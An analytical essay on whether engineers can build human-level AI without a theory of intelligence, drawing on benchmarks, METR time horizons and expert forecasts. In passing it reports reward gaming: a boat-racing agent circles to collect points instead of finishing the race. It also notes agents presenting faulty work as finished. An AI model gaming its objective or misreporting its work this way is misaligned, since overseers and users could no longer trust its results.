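Language models are the best evidence that people can engineer intelligence without identifying the traits that make it up. Developers first train them to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The error is one bit if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and ten bits if it gave it 1/1,024. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error. That average is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of what they actually want.

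But predicting text well takes many other abilities. Someone who has to guess what follows "17 × 24 =" does best by multiplying. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3, which they trained only to predict text. After seeing a few worked examples in its instructions, it could translate, answer questions and add pairs of three-digit numbers correctly about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers looked for 2,000 of the addition problems in the training text and found only 17, so the model can't have memorised most of the answers.

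Training a network on prediction can also produce internal structure that its designers did not specify. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without giving it a description of the board. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a different board position, the network's predictions changed to match.

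So engineers can increase many of the abilities that make up intelligence without first identifying them. Training improved both translation and arithmetic, although nobody had specified what either consists of. In Gould and Lewontin's terms, these abilities are spandrels, by-products of learning to predict. One training method now produces a single network that is good at translation, programming and mathematics. This counts against Tooby's "iron law" that any program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others, and against his inference that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover. He may still be partly right, since the network may contain many specialised parts, but engineers did not have to design those parts or work out how to join them.

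However, this depended on the training data as well as the objective, because the models were learning from people's work. A model trained on weather records with next-word prediction would learn to forecast the weather instead.

After the first stage, developers usually also train a model to give answers that people rate highly and to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. These objectives require someone to decide what counts as good, and a system may raise its score without doing what the designers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the route. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

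### Games without instructions

Chollet designed a series of tests to find out whether systems trained on so much text can learn something new. In the first, now called ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent, and in 2024 the much larger GPT-4o scored about 5 per cent. Language models were good at many other things by then, but training them to predict the next word had left them far behind most people at this kind of learning.

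In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent. OpenAI had trained the model to reason at length before answering by rewarding it for correct answers. The training also included three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so under Chollet's definition part of the score should be attributed to experience. Several models had passed 97 per cent by the summer of 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and how to win, and the score reflects how few actions they need compared with people. People can solve every game. According to the foundation, the best score by a leading AI system at release was 0.50 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but a preview version of it scored only 0.37 per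 cent on the new games. A near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-1's grid puzzles was evidently a poor predictor of how well a system could learn an unfamiliar game.

The gap then closed quickly. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September it reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, obtained with different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out its moves. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies. The higher one came from a harness with features designed by OpenAI for managing that record.

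Anyone who said in March that these methods could not solve such games would have been wrong by September. But neither figure directly measures the trait in Chollet's definition. The scoring counts the actions a system takes while playing, but not how much it practised on similar games during training. The foundation keeps the official games private, which stops systems from memorising them, but developers can still train on similar ones. Nobody can calculate the denominator in Chollet's formula without knowing how much of this training they did.

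The two harnesses also raise the question of whether the score measures the model alone or the model with its software. People play better when they can take notes, and nobody thinks that is cheating. If OpenAI's features would help with any long task, 99.9 per cent is a fair score for the model and software together. The score would be less impressive if the features helped mainly with these games. OpenAI says Astra has saturated the test, meaning there is no room left to improve, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

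*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on learning efficiency may tie intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the tests measure aptitude for those puzzles. It also finds that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass easily. The drop in scores from the grids to the first results on the games is good evidence that ARC-AGI-1 had the first problem. The best way to find out whether ARC-AGI-3 has it too is to give the systems that did well another unfamiliar test that people find easy.

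### When the test is wrong

Tests of practical work might seem safer than puzzles, because fixing a program is useful in itself. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects. A system writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI paid software developers to screen the problems in 2024, and AI companies then used the scores to show how well their models could program.

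In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit concluding that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up roughly one in six problems in the whole benchmark. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

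These faults push the score in opposite directions. For example, a check might require part of the program to have a name that the problem never mentions. A good programmer would fail, but a system that remembered the original correction would pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore mean better memory rather than better programming. This fits a warning associated with the economist Charles Goodhart that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

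The audit shows that even a narrow, useful ability with an apparently clear test is hard to measure well, and that experts can take years to notice the test's flaws. It does not show that the models can't program, since many of the other problems had sound checks and programmers use these models every day.

Test designers can reduce memorisation by writing new problems after a model's training, or by setting problems that nobody has solved yet. This works best in fields such as mathematics, where someone can check an answer without knowing it beforehand. It helps much less with wisdom, which Chalmers mentions as a capacity that measured intelligence might not track, because markers would disagree about which answers were wise.

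## Whether builders need a theory of intelligence, and how near they are

People who think human-level AI is far off often cite how little we understand intelligence. Nobody can explain how a brain produces intelligent behaviour, and tests of intelligence keep turning out to have flaws, so it seems unlikely that anyone will soon build an intelligent machine. This argument assumes that people must understand a thing before they can build it. SelfAwarePatterns' *A machine in the likeness of a human mind* (2015) states this assumption bluntly, claiming that we are about as likely to accidentally make a mind as a game console. Deutsch similarly holds that engineers cannot build a general intelligence without a theory of it.

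### What a good theory would provide

The theoretical neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith (2015), in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, also gives theory a central role, but he is an optimist. As Hill (2015), in *Future Games*, summarises his position, current theories of cognition, together with advanced technology and enough money, will lead to machines with sophisticated minds within five decades. Hill objected that the best argument anyone could construct from his paper was circular. Eliasmith replied that anyone who wanted a formal argument could have this one:

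1. If we have a good theory and the technology to implement it, then we can build an agent with a mind.
2. We have a good and improving theory, and will have the technology within 50 years.
3. So we will be able to build an agent with a mind within 50 years.

This argument is valid, though he meant the paper to offer considerations that make the premises likely, not a proof. His conclusion is also about minds, which is more than the strong AI claim requires.

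Rejecting premise 2 by denying that the theory is good leaves the conclusion unsupported but doesn't show that it is false. Premise 1 makes a good theory sufficient, given the technology, but doesn't make it necessary, so it leaves open the possibility that builders could succeed without one. To conclude that nobody is near because nobody has a good theory, a critic needs the extra premise that builders cannot succeed without one.

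Yudkowsky and Soares reject the premise that builders need a theory of intelligence. They note on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that engineers know how the computers running a language model work, but mostly do not know what the activity inside the model means. The models write working programs even though engineers lack this understanding.

People can understand the process that makes a product without understanding the product itself. A dog breeder can produce a good sheepdog without knowing anything about its brain. Similarly, AI developers understand training much better than they understand the networks it produces. In 2020, for example, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls predictably as developers add computing power, data and adjustable numbers. The game console is therefore a poor comparison, because no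 known process can improve a bad console through a million small changes, as training can improve a network.

### Steam engines and nuclear reactors

The steam engine came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712, and James Watt's improved design, patented in 1769, used roughly a quarter as much coal. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of what limits a heat engine only in 1824, and he still treated heat as a fluid, an error physicists corrected around 1850. The early builders knew some useful science, including that the atmosphere exerts pressure and that steam leaves a partial vacuum when it condenses. They also measured an engine's performance by how much water it could raise per bushel of coal. If a change improved that figure, they could keep it without knowing why it helped.

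Building a nuclear reactor required a theory. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence in December 1938 that uranium atoms were splitting, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, in Chicago, four years later. It is hard to see how anyone could have built one by tinkering, because a pile of uranium that is even slightly too small cannot sustain a reaction. The reaction keeps going only if each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Fermi's team estimated this average at 0.87 for an early pile in New York, which meant that 1,000 fissions would lead to about 250 in the tenth generation and less than one in the fiftieth. The team could tell that 0.87 was progress because they knew from the theory what to measure in a pile that didn't work.

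Nuclear reactors had already formed in nature. About two billion years ago, uranium ore at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, sustained chain reactions by itself, which was possible because natural uranium then contained more of the isotope that splits easily. So an unguided natural process can produce something that engineers cannot build without understanding it. But the engineered reactor also shows that needing a theory does not have to mean a long wait.

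These examples show that builders can sometimes succeed without a theory, but not that they always can. Steam engine builders could see partial success without one, whereas reactor builders could not. Language models have so far been more like steam engines, because developers can tell from prediction error whether each change has helped. Abilities that nobody can score may be more like reactors. The evidence on how close builders are to engineering intelligence is therefore easier to interpret if we separate work that a computer can mark from work that it can't.

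### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress on work a computer can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent, which is a model with software that lets it use tools, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

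P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b determines how fast the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The horizon therefore grew more than 270-fold in about three years, doubling every four to five months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a similar doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month by about the summer of 2027.

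That extrapolation relies on uncertain measurements. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and even shorter estimates are rough. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, lists a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent.

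Equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart therefore represents less progress than it appears to, and the later growth represents more.

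Fifty per cent reliability is also a low standard for unchecked work. At 80 per cent reliability, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is only about 70 minutes. GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, had a 50 per cent horizon of 5.9 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 66 minutes. The 50 per cent horizon therefore doubled between the two models, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. This could be noise, given the wide intervals, and METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates over the longer term.

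METR says that a 16-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do two days of an employee's work. The people it timed were new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and success criteria, and agents do worse when the work is messy or when people judge its overall quality. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The chart is strong evidence of very fast improvement, but we can't use it to predict when AI will reach human level.

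### Problems with and without known answers

Computers can also check work in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, can take a specialist days to solve. The model submits a short program that returns the answer.

When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 private problems, or 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19 per cent, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

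That last score comes from a corrected set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100 per cent on the old version, so some of the jump from 38 per cent probably reflects better questions. The corrected set has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one.

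OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems, but this access does not seem to explain its models' success. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see, and only 25 per cent of those it could. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it missed at most one of the hidden ones.

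Results are very different on problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. Mathematicians had solved none of them, so this is hardly evidence that Astra is worse than people, but it shows how much a score can fall when nobody has confirmed beforehand that a problem has a reachable answer. A fixed list is also more informative than companies' announcements, because it includes the failures.

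The Erdős problems suggest that a task can be hard to learn even when its answers can be marked automatically. Lean can confirm a finished proof, but a mathematician has to judge whether an unfinished one is going in the right direction. The same kind of judgement is a large part of research in other fields.

### Whether agents can do research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on one of the papers. Two cases are very few, and newer models have appeared since, but the failure is informative because the agents succeeded at the engineering.

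METR found a similar pattern in November, after adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence on public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the harder tests. In one, models designed new ways of testing AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

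AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

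In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart, and the forecasts that rely on it, greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He is right that the chart's time horizons are too long for such work. An agent that completes 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, while METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model from the spring.

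Naam also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80 per cent reliability rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But growth looks faster at lower reliability. The agents succeeded more often at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than at tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with METR's trend. This comparison is uncertain, though, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved.

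People still direct most of the work. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind its Astra models came mostly from people, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas. The researchers also thought they were better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, but one doubted this advantage would last.

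Some evidence supports that doubt. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of how well a system designs experiments and interprets the results. On eight tasks from AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the average of 24 human experts, at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt. The test does not cover how well a system chooses problems. So machines seem to be gaining some research judgement, at least when someone has already told them what to study.

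AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI. These estimates are hard to check because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered useful. They are also based on an index of tasks that are easy to mark, so the models' judgement may not have improved as quickly.

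### Forecasts and what they are about

Forecasters often mean different things by human-level AI, so the table gives some prominent forecasts with their definitions. Chalmers made his forecast when he set out the evolutionary argument. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and said nobody had come close to finding them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group, and its latest figures come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

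| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, 2010 | AI at least as intelligent as an average human, judged by behaviour | Surprising before about 2040; more likely than not by 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it comes before 2100 |
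| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI, July 2026 | One system that passes a Turing test, handles ambiguous sentences, does well in school mathematics and learns a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI, July 2026 | One system that passes a longer Turing test, does well in exams and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | AI so good that a company would rather keep it than the best human research team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
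| Lifland and colleagues, expert-dominating AI, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread, since a machine could replace every AI researcher but be unable to assemble a model car. Definitions do not explain the largest disagreement, however. The institute's standard is no harder to meet than expert-dominating AI, yet its experts' median date is more than twenty years later. Timing may explain a little of the gap, because the experts answered before Astra's release and METR's study of Anthropic. Most of it seems to be real disagreement about how much present methods will achieve.

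Older forecasts were usually too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion and write beautiful music within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far more intelligent than any person by 2000. In 1996 a young Eliezer Yudkowsky expected runaway machine intelligence by 2021, but he later withdrew this estimate, which was based on hardware trends. Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2030 could still come true.

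Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had seen fairly good arguments that METR's horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2 hours 17 minutes. But according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, which is below METR's range or just inside it.

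The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake in August. Even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, the speedup the group later inferred from METR's report. The group then made its forecasts earlier. In one method, it kept only the runs of the old model that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. This is reasonable if the model is basically right and its settings were too cautious, but the few remaining runs may be a poor guide if the model has a more fundamental flaw. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

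Others who take the METR study seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little below one half. He would be surprised if none existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had tried to slow progress down. It no longer seems reasonable to dismiss dates like these just because earlier optimists were wrong, since the current forecasts rest on measured progress that those optimists did not have. But a forecast that moves by a year or more within three months is too unstable to base a ten-year plan on.

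### What LeCun and Marcus doubt

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, still held in September 2026 that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. Young children learn how objects behave by watching and handling them, and can then imagine what an action would do before trying it. LeCun wants machines to learn a similar model of the world, mostly from video and other sensory data, and to plan by using it to predict what their actions would do.

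He has also argued that a system which writes one piece of text after another must eventually go wrong. If each piece has a chance e of ruining the answer, an answer of n pieces survives with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each piece of text has a one-in-a-thousand chance, e, of introducing a mistake, an answer of 1,000 pieces is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces is correct about once in 22,000 tries. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and cannot be repaired. A programming agent can correct some mistakes by running its code, reading the error message and trying again. Agents now complete tasks that require far more than 10,000 pieces of text, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for them.

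LeCun's point about world models is stronger. One reply is that language models can build world models when a task requires them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. However, the games take place on small grids with fixed rules. What happens when you pull a wet plate out from under a stack of others is much harder to write down as rules, and Astra's success is little evidence that language models can predict it.

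In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim that Astra is AGI. He has long argued that neural networks are reliable only on cases similar to their training data, and that more data and computing will not fix this. He favours hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. The uneven results at OpenAI fit his view well, as do agents that present faulty work as finished. Astra's scores on new games and hidden mathematics problems fit it less well, unless almost any problem a network solves is counted as similar to its training data.

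Developers could also follow Marcus's advice soon. Agents already write programs, run them and keep notes, which makes them hybrids of a sort. Marcus could therefore be right that networks need symbols but wrong about how long adding them will take. LeCun's view also leaves the date open, because it depends on how soon somebody makes his alternative work. Neither thinks human-level AI is impossible.

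### Near to what

Most of these forecasts are about desk work. None requires a machine to maintain itself or have its own goals, and a machine could fulfil them while still being what van Rooij and colleagues would call a "decoy" or Jaeger would call a mimic. The evidence reasonably supports calling this kind of performance "near". Present systems already do some research tasks that take people hours, and they improve every few months. Their main weakness is judging which problems to pursue, which has begun to look measurable but could still take decades to overcome.

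No existing trend can be extrapolated to predict when engineers might build something with agency like an organism's. Biologists have not built a living cell from scratch or simulated everything a worm does, and nobody knows how to measure whether a program is part of the way to having its own needs. METR's tests would not measure this even if their tasks were extended to a thousand hours. The problem resembles trying to build a nuclear reactor before anyone knew about fission. Someone may find the right theory and then progress quickly.

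Coping with an unfamiliar room is somewhere between the two. A household robot needs some of the sensing and acting that animals are good at, though not a metabolism, and people can measure progress on those skills. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI systems, introduced a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. A few years of such results would show whether progress on desk work carries over to controlling a body, at least a simulated one.

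Someone can therefore expect machines to outperform most professionals by 2030 and also expect no artificial bee this century. These expectations are in some tension, though, because if machines become better than people at research, they will also research biology, and building a cell might then take much less time than human progress so far suggests.
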